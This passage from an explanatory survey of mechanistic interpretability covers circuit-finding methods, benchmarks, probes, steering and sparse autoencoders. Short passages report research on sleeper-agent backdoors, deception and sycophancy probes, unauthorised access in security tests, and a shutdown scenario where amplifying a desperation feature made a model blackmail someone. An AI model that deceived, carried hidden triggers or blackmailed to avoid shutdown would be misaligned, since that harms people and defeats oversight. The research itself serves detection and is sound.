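The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and then makes one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all the parts together. In the small network this gives the exact effects of the two hidden units, because the output is one minus the other. It fails for the input x₁ at (1, 1), where the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of changing x₁ to −1 is 0, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that the estimate nonetheless recovered known circuits better on average than the existing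 methods, including ACDC.

Integrated gradients addressed the problem of the flat region for inputs, and researchers have applied the same method here, averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

| Method | Runs for each pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of every connection | One per connection |
| ACDC | One per connection tested, up to 32,000 for GPT-2 small |
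| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| With integrated gradients, varying the input | A small multiple of that, usually with 5 steps |
| With integrated gradients, varying activations layer by layer | About 5 steps for every layer |

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, most new methods came with their own tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a common one, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit tasks are indirect-object sentences, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark scores a circuit C by its faithfulness:

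f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every part patched. A circuit with the same logit difference as the full network scores 1. Since a method can return circuits of any size, the benchmark measures f for sizes from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them. The area under the curve, called CPR, is high for circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, is low for circuits that behave like the full network.

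The table gives CMD for three of the combinations of task and model. The last column is for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. In that column, a score of 1 means that a method ranks every connection in the circuit above every connection outside it, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Replacement | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
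|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | Patch | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | Patch | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching | Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching | Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | Patch | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | Patch | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

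Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best overall. Its average CMD across the eleven combinations of task and model was 0.07, slightly better than plain attribution patching's 0.08. Random circuits averaged 0.72. Its lead on CPR was larger, 1.56 against 0.93.

Exact patching performed poorly on models other than GPT-2 small, although it computes the quantity that the faster methods estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they could run it on only a few examples, and because the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

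Circuits found by patching beat those found with mean or optimal ablation, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because the test also uses patching. The score in the last column instead compares a ranking with a known answer and involves no ablation at test time. There, plain attribution patching did slightly worse with patches than with mean or optimal ablation. So some of patching's advantage in the other columns probably comes from the match between the method and the test.

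The benchmark then became the basis of a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the scores of several methods, and from discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) later reached first place with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a ranking of the parts by gradient descent. At each step it picks a circuit size at random, keeps that many of the top-ranked parts, patches the rest, and adjusts the ranking so that the kept parts perform the task better. The paper also extends the benchmark to individual neurons and more tasks, under the name MIB+.

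A CPR of 5.6 is possible because logit differences have no upper limit. A circuit that matched the full network at every size would score 1, but one that leaves out the parts that restrain the model's preference for the right answer can score far higher. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared the released circuits with those from their own method and traced most of the CPR lead to this overshoot. On CMD, which penalises overshoot, their circuits averaged about 0.24 and the leaderboard winner's about 0.92. The winner's circuits did recover the behaviour at smaller sizes. The best method on the benchmark therefore depends on whether the aim is to find parts that can do the task or to represent the model faithfully.

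### Parts that hide one another

Any test that removes one input of the small network at a time misses the effect of both, because each input masks the other's removal. Wang and colleagues met the same problem when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They picked out the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal and called them backup name movers.

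They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that later layers also compensate in a language model trained without it. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

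Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain what a single patch measures when parts interact. A researcher can start from the normal prompt and insert one activation from the contrasting prompt, which they call noising. Or the researcher can start from the contrasting prompt and restore one activation from the normal run, which they call denoising. For x₁ in the small network, with (1, 1) as the normal input and (0, 0) as the contrast, noising gives an effect of 0 because x₂ still produces the full output. Denoising gives an effect of 1. In general,

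noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

so the interaction here is −1. For the hidden units, whose contributions simply add up, the interaction is 0 and both directions agree.

In the indirect-object circuit, one name mover has a denoising effect of 2.58, which ranks first among the 144 heads, but a noising effect of only 0.29, which ranks twelfth. Ranking heads by denoising instead does not solve the problem, because the heads that detect the repeated name then almost drop out of the ranking. Restoring one of them has little effect unless the heads that use its output are also working.

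Interactions between heads can also make removing more of them less harmful than removing fewer. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the score of the right name while the circuit works, but push towards the wrong name once the circuit is patched. It is therefore hard to say whether those heads are a cause of the right answer without specifying which other heads are working.

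Mueller adds that the last part of a causal chain need not depend on the first, even when each part depends on the one before it. In the small network, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the first hidden unit from 2 to 1, and lowering that unit alone changes the output. But changing x₁ does not change the output, because the second hidden unit falls by the same amount. A researcher who assembles a circuit link by link can therefore end up with a path whose start has no effect on its end.

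A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on the replacement value. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside the indirect-object circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched those heads with activations from a single contrasting prompt, it fell by 1.44. The gap is large enough to change a reader's opinion of the circuit considerably, though the replacement value may not account for all of it, because the two teams also patched different word positions.

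Tests on artificial networks can miss these problems, so a method that works in the tests may still fail on a trained model. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found essentially no interaction between parts in 99 of them.

### Where a model stores a fact

The argument about what a localised effect proves was sharpest in research on how models store facts. In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues tested which parts of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They ran the prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored activations from the normal run a few at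 a time. Restoring those of the middle-layer MLPs at the last word of the name did the most to recover the answer. They concluded that these MLPs store the fact. To support this, they developed a method called ROME, which edits the weights of one such MLP so that the model gives a different answer, even to rephrased questions.

In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues edited facts at many different layers to test whether edits work best where the tracing effect is largest, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The tracing effect for a fact was almost no help in predicting where an edit to it would succeed. Success depended much more on which layer they edited than on the tracing effect.

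In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch examined the opposite inference, from the success of an edit to the location of the behaviour. They studied truthfulness instead of single facts, and searched for the best possible edit to a given set of attention heads. Editing randomly chosen heads could work as well as editing the heads that a localisation method had selected. In that setting, a successful edit was hardly any evidence that the behaviour was located in the edited heads.

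The small network illustrates a possible reason. Halving the weight on its first hidden unit brings the output at (1, 1) down to 0, and so does doubling the weight on the second, but neither edit shows which unit was responsible for the original output. Causal tracing may still correctly identify which activations carried the information in the runs it compared, but that would not mean that the fact is stored only there or that a repair has to be made there.

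The same caution applies to a result from Arora and colleagues, who used their ranking method on the weights that changed when Meta turned the base version of Llama-3.1 8B into an assistant. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values was enough to remove the assistant's refusals while keeping its other abilities. The result shows that those weights matter for refusal. Showing that refusal is located in them would also require knowing how well the best edit to a different 1% would work.

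### Testing parts together

Defenders of the experimental approach accept most of these problems but argue that better experiments can solve them. If parts hide one another's effects, researchers can remove them together. Testing every combination is infeasible, so the new methods search for informative ones. A later section covers how much computation guaranteed searches need and the fact that several circuits can be equally valid.

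Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score based on removing parts one at a time from the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They scored the ranking by how often it placed one of the eight known backups above another head, where chance is 0.5. Their method scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the score dropped to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The method needs someone to supply a list of primary heads first.

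The method in *Slaying the Hydra* does not need such a list. It learns which sets of parts are worth patching together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. It can also hold some later parts at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. These held parts are witnesses in the sense of the opening section. In the indirect-object circuit, ordinary patching of each group gives an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers. With witnesses, the effect is 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

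The overall results are less dramatic. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in three models, scoring the damage caused by removing the top-ranked heads and giving extra weight to small circuits. With one configuration per model, the method averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by ordinary one-at-a-time patching. The two methods tied on faithfulness. Tuning the configuration for each task widened the lead, especially in how specific the circuits were to the task, but it brought back some of the case-by-case adjustment that a general procedure should avoid. Fixing all the available witnesses worsened the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1. The clearest practical gain was speed, with the method taking about 15 minutes on Llama-3.1 and exact patching taking 97.

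Optimal ablation is meant to settle the choice of replacement value by using the same value for every example, the one that does the least harm. Its defenders prefer it because any remaining damage should then come from losing information. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues could run only a version that needed less compute, and it did about as well as mean ablation. In the small network, the two methods are identical if harm is measured by squared error, because the constant closest to a unit's activations is then their average. A person still has to choose the inputs and the definition of harm that the optimiser uses.

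The remaining reply is to choose the contrasting prompt more carefully. When the two prompts are almost the same, activations change less and interactions shrink. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads. For sentences that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For indirect-object sentences, the correlation was 0.92 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names.

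The closest contrast isn't always the best choice, because it can give cleaner numbers but miss part of the mechanism. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the sentence, while using three unrelated names removes the repetition. With the swap, the noising ranking puts all four induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, outside the top 26. With unrelated names, one of them comes second. The swap tests how the model picks between two names, and unrelated names also test how it notices that a name has occurred twice.

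Much of the remaining human work also lies in choosing contrasts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes constructing well-formed prompt pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. The toolkit can generate pairs from a structured dataset, such as a table of questions and answers, once the user fills in a template. For a behaviour like the unauthorised access in Anthropic's security tests, an investigator would first have to decide whether the contrasting prompt should change the task, the evidence that the target was real, or the instructions about what the model was allowed to do.

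## What probes can and cannot show about causes

Patching can show that an attention head matters, but not what information its activation carries. Investigators usually want an answer in terms of concepts, such as whether a model treated a request as dangerous or a statement as false. The standard way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations.

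To build a linear probe, a researcher collects a few hundred or a few thousand examples and labels each one, say 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The researcher runs them through the network, saves the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · h + b

is high for label 1 and low for label 0. The network itself does not change. Since w has one entry for each entry of h, it defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along that direction. A cheaper variant, the mean difference, takes w to be the average activation for label 1 minus the average for label 0.

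The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in training and measures either its accuracy or its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### One recipe for any property

Probing is a general procedure: a person names a property and labels some examples, and the remaining steps are the same for every property, layer and network. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) ran the same pipeline on three behaviours in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Deception was easiest to predict from layer 12, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) from layer 19, and whether a conversation was high-stakes from layer 20.

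Probes can also detect behaviour that nobody included in the training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters took the difference between a model's mean activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to being asked whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.99. The experimenters explained that triggered and normal activations lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. The probe was therefore very good at detecting the behaviour but gave only weak evidence that a concept of danger caused it.

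Probes often perform worse on data that differ from their training data. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The best probes scored 1.00 on new examples of this kind and 0.99 on scenarios where, as in training, only the instructions differed. On role-playing scenarios, where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed, the best score was 0.71. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their model was too small, because an earlier probe on a model with 70 billion weights scored 0.96 on the same scenarios. But they also cite a direct comparison for high-stakes probes, where the score rose only from 0.89 with 8 billion weights to 0.92 with 70 billion. Model size therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

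Deception may also be too varied for one probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single probe for all types of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound, since they chose the matches after seeing the results. Getting near it in practice requires knowing in advance which type of deception to expect.

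### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that works on all new data may have found information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network's hidden state stores both inputs, h = (x₁, x₂), and its output copies the first entry. A probe with w = (0, 1) recovers x₂ perfectly, but changing the second entry of h doesn't affect the output.

Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Good enough instruments might make this possible, but the pond would still not represent the word. Millière and Buckner give three conditions for saying that an activation represents something: it carries information about the thing, it affects behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

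Language models can be in this state for much of their training, with information in their activations that they do not yet use. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from many points in training. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could predict the target label of Xun's test items with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The largest model's own answers started near chance, at 0.52, and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

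### Random labels as a control

Another worry is that the probe has learned the task by itself. A probe for parts of speech might simply memorise that "dog" is a noun, in which case its accuracy shows only that the activations identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every distinct word a random tag and training the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Because the tags have no pattern, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined

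selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

and applied it to ELMo, an early language model. The table shows the results for the first layer, in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any set of tags. Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems easiest to read a property from. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

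*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should learn the tags equally well from any activations. The paper's own prompt-based probe was the least selective on control tasks, although its other tests suggested the opposite. In any case, control tasks test only what the probe has learned. A probe for x₂ could be highly selective even though x₂ has no effect on the output.

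### Removing the property

A more direct test of use is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. For a single direction w, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the example above, this sets the second entry to 0 and the output stays the same, as it should.

In a real network, removing one direction is rarely enough to stop linear probes from predicting a property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, and removed the probe's directions. They repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time before any removal, and they measured how often it still did so afterwards. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

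| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing information about where phrases start and end did not make its predictions worse, even though probes could find these boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one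 percentage point, so the finding that BERT does not use them holds only when the word is visible.

The large drops are hard to interpret because the procedure removed up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations to eliminate grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, or 41 for grammatical relations. It lowered word prediction accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered it to 86.8%. This is stronger evidence that BERT uses something in those directions, but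 the measured loss ranges from 7 to 87 points depending on the removal method.

A deeper problem is that properties can be correlated in the data. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, removing x₂ completely also removes x₁, so the output changes even if it depends only on x₁. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for such side effects by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its later layers. For most properties, word prediction recovered almost fully or exceeded its original level, but for grammatical relations it recovered to only 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too. Even a full recovery would not rule out side effects. In the example, giving back x₂ would restore the output perfectly because x₂ always equals x₁. If removal has no effect, the network may have a backup, as it did for the name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

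### Steering along the probe's direction

Researchers can also add a multiple of w to the activations and see whether the network's behaviour moves towards the property. The network may use the property even if its behaviour does not change. Suppose that h = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), that x₁ and x₂ vary independently, and that the output is the sum of the two entries, x₁ + 2x₂. A probe recovers x₁ by subtracting the second entry from the first, so w = (1, −1). Adding w to h raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount, so the output stays the same even though it depends on x₁. The mean difference between examples with x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0 is (1, 0), and adding that raises the output by 1, just as raising x₁ by 1 does.

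The same conflict appears in language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested three models with 8 to 12 billion weights in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They built a series of directions running from one like (1, −1), which corrects for how activations vary among examples with the same label, to the mean difference. They matched the directions by how much they disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best direction for prediction did. The best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, but the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

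Researchers disagree about how often steering along a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour at all. In *Don't Ask* (2026), a separate model judged which of two responses showed more of the intended state. It picked the response steered towards that state in 63% to 97% of pairs, with a median of 82%. The effect grew with the strength of the push in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept. In Xun's experiments, steering along the probe's direction was no better than a random push in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. The two set-ups were very different. *Don't Ask* steered five layers at once and judged whole responses, whereas Xun steered one layer, measured the preference for one particular answer, and included many partly trained models.

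The kind of property probably matters as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven attempts to find a direction that makes answers correct, one of them using the probe's own weights. None consistently raised the success rate on new questions, although the tests were small. Steering towards "correct" may fail when the model doesn't have the right answer. Bajwa and Poesio found that, on new data, steering towards deception changed the model's judgements of whether the assistant in a transcript was being deceptive, but hardly changed how deceptive its own replies were.

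A network may use only some of the information a probe relies on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder, which the next section explains. Ablating features that weighed heavily both in the probe and in the model's choice between "True" and "False" flipped 13–27% of its answers. Ablating the same number of features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9% when they averaged over five resamples of the data. In one test, nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of which was correct, so ablating the features changed the answers without making the model more honest.

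### How far a probe narrows the search

Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening. This saves the most work when a property is easiest to read near where it affects the output. Bajwa and Poesio found this for deception in Llama-3.1-8B, which they could read best at layer 12 and steer best at layers 11 to 15. But they could read sycophancy and high stakes best at layers 19 and 20 and steer them best at layers 6 to 10, so someone who looked for the cause only where the probe worked best would have started about ten layers too late.

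*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for simple factual completions. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering the early layers had no effect. A better check was to apply the model's own output layer to the activations at an intermediate layer and measure how often the right answer ranked first. Across 24 groups of concepts, the best score on this check correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. Part of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero and could not be steered. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the larger ones. The check also works only for single-token answers.

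Better guides of this kind can show researchers where to intervene on a concept, but a person still has to think of the concept and label examples of it. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for the link between "charles" and yes/no questions, which Sundararajan and colleagues found by attribution.

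## The view that the network supplies its own variables

A more ambitious approach than probing takes the concepts from the network itself. If training builds networks out of natural units, a general method could extract those units, and researchers could then search a known list for the main causes of a behaviour. They would still have to choose the measure, the comparison and the range of inputs, but not the candidate variables.

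The boldest form of this idea, the strong feature hypothesis, is that a network computes entirely with directions in its activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both claims are true, a long enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the network. Results on probing and steering support a weaker hypothesis fairly well, which is that networks represent many concepts as directions. Finding thousands of such directions does not establish the strong hypothesis, because the rest of the computation might work in some other way.

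### Superposition

Early studies found that many neurons, the obvious candidates for natural units, responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation became superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

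Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way, if their activations can be negative. The three directions point 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−½, √3/2),  d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

When a concept is present, the network adds its direction to the activations h. A later unit detects concept i by computing ReLU(dᵢ · h). If only concept 1 is present, the three units output 1, 0 and 0, because ReLU turns the overlap of −½ with the other two directions into 0. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, their units output only ½ each, and if all three are present, the directions cancel and every unit outputs 0. The scheme works when the concepts rarely occur together. Since the first neuron changes with all three concepts, someone who studied it alone would think it had several unrelated meanings.

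Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues connect it with compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, provided most of the entries are zero. Similar methods might still recover a network's concepts from its activations if only a few concepts are active at a time.

However, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In the simplest, the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two concepts lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each of the two neurons responds to both.

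### Learning a list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. It computes a strength z for every feature, then uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

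‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths of the active features. In the example with two neurons, the autoencoder can represent concept 2 with the single feature d₂ at a strength of 1. If it used features that point along the neurons instead, it would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the directions that the network uses.

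An autoencoder with a longer list of features doesn't always come closer to the network's own variables. Suppose a network represents four colours and five shapes with nine perpendicular directions, and represents a red circle by adding "red" to "circle". The autoencoder's sparsity penalty is 2 if it uses those two features, but only √2, or about 1.41, if it uses a single "red circle" feature that points halfway between them. With enough features, it can lower this penalty by learning the 20 combinations instead of the nine directions the network uses. In the extreme case, it could learn one feature for each training example.

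The loss also does not measure how the network uses the activations afterwards. A feature can help reconstruct them and have an obvious meaning without affecting the output.

In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's series of interpretability articles, that they had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Many had clear meanings, and some clearly affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

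But the reconstructions lost a good deal. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's version usually made a language model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Claflin adds in *Feature Integration Spaces* that the features can remain polysemantic even when the reconstruction is good.

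In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and it gave work on them a lower priority (Hendrycks and Hiscott, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, AI Frontiers, 2025). This is evidence against using their features to detect a concept that someone can already name and label, where a probe has an obvious advantage. It is less informative about using them to find concepts that nobody has thought of.

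### Linking the features into graphs

To trace causes, researchers also need to know how the features affect one another. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what an MLP does. It receives the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output, again through a long list of features of which only a few are active. Each feature reads from the model's running total along one direction, e, and writes to it along another, d. The direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j is therefore a simple product:

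effect of i on j = zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The effects also pass through attention heads and normalisation steps, which rescale the running total. The researcher fixes both at their values from the run under study, so the effects remain products of this kind. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to all later layers, which shortens the chains. The result is an attribution graph that links the words of the prompt to the possible next words through the active features. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into the graph as unexplained error.

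Anthropic published the method and a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions, between "Dallas" and "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which confirmed that the model used this intermediate step. The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, the graphs don't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another.

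A transcoder can also match a network's outputs without matching its mechanism, a problem that Anthropic examined in a toy model in July 2025. The two-input network from the opening section can illustrate it. If both inputs are always 0 or 1, adding up these three features reproduces every output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The features mean "only the first input", "only the second input" and "both". At most one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them over the network's hidden units, whose activations are 2 and 1 when both inputs are 1. The third feature is identical to the network's second hidden unit, but the network subtracts its value and the transcoder adds it. Someone who relied on the transcoder would conclude that suppressing it when both inputs are 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but suppressing the unit raises the output to 2. Testing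 new inputs would expose the error, since at (0.5, 0.5) the network's output is 1 and the transcoder's is 0.

### Two features that look like "green"

Even when the features are real, choosing the right one from the list can be difficult. Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most strongly and the words whose scores it raises directly. In preliminary work published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested how well these descriptions predict a feature's effects.

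Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, in one word. Two features in its middle layers, A and B, were active on the same word of the prompt. Both responded to texts about green, mainly in computer code, and both raised the model's scores for words meaning green. Suppressing A left the answer as "Green", while suppressing B changed it to "Red".

Features A and B differed in the later features they connected to. The researchers ranked these later features by connection strength, weighted by how the two connected features activate together in ordinary text. Feature A led to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. Feature B led to features for naming colours in many languages, including one that makes the model say "green". If this reading was right, feature A should matter for a question about codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing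 feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, suppressing only one of the features affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, several times per group and with the candidates in different orders. The score was

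(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so that 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it raises | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing. Adding the connections improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355, a modest gain on a small test. With ten equally weighted groups, moving the right feature from last place to first in one group would improve the average by 0.1. Each group was also designed to contain exactly one effective feature, but an investigator with a real case doesn't know whether any candidate will work.

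The researchers tried the same approach on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail the person. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing it. Amplifying that one made the model blackmail the person, and amplifying the others had no effect. This shows that amplifying the feature can cause blackmail, but testing whether the feature is the main cause when a model blackmails without intervention would require suppressing it in a model that does so.

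### The case for ordinary neurons

Nick Cammarata helped to find the early examples of polysemantic neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. In Cammarata's view, a network's neurons are already its natural units, so researchers don't need a second network to untangle them.

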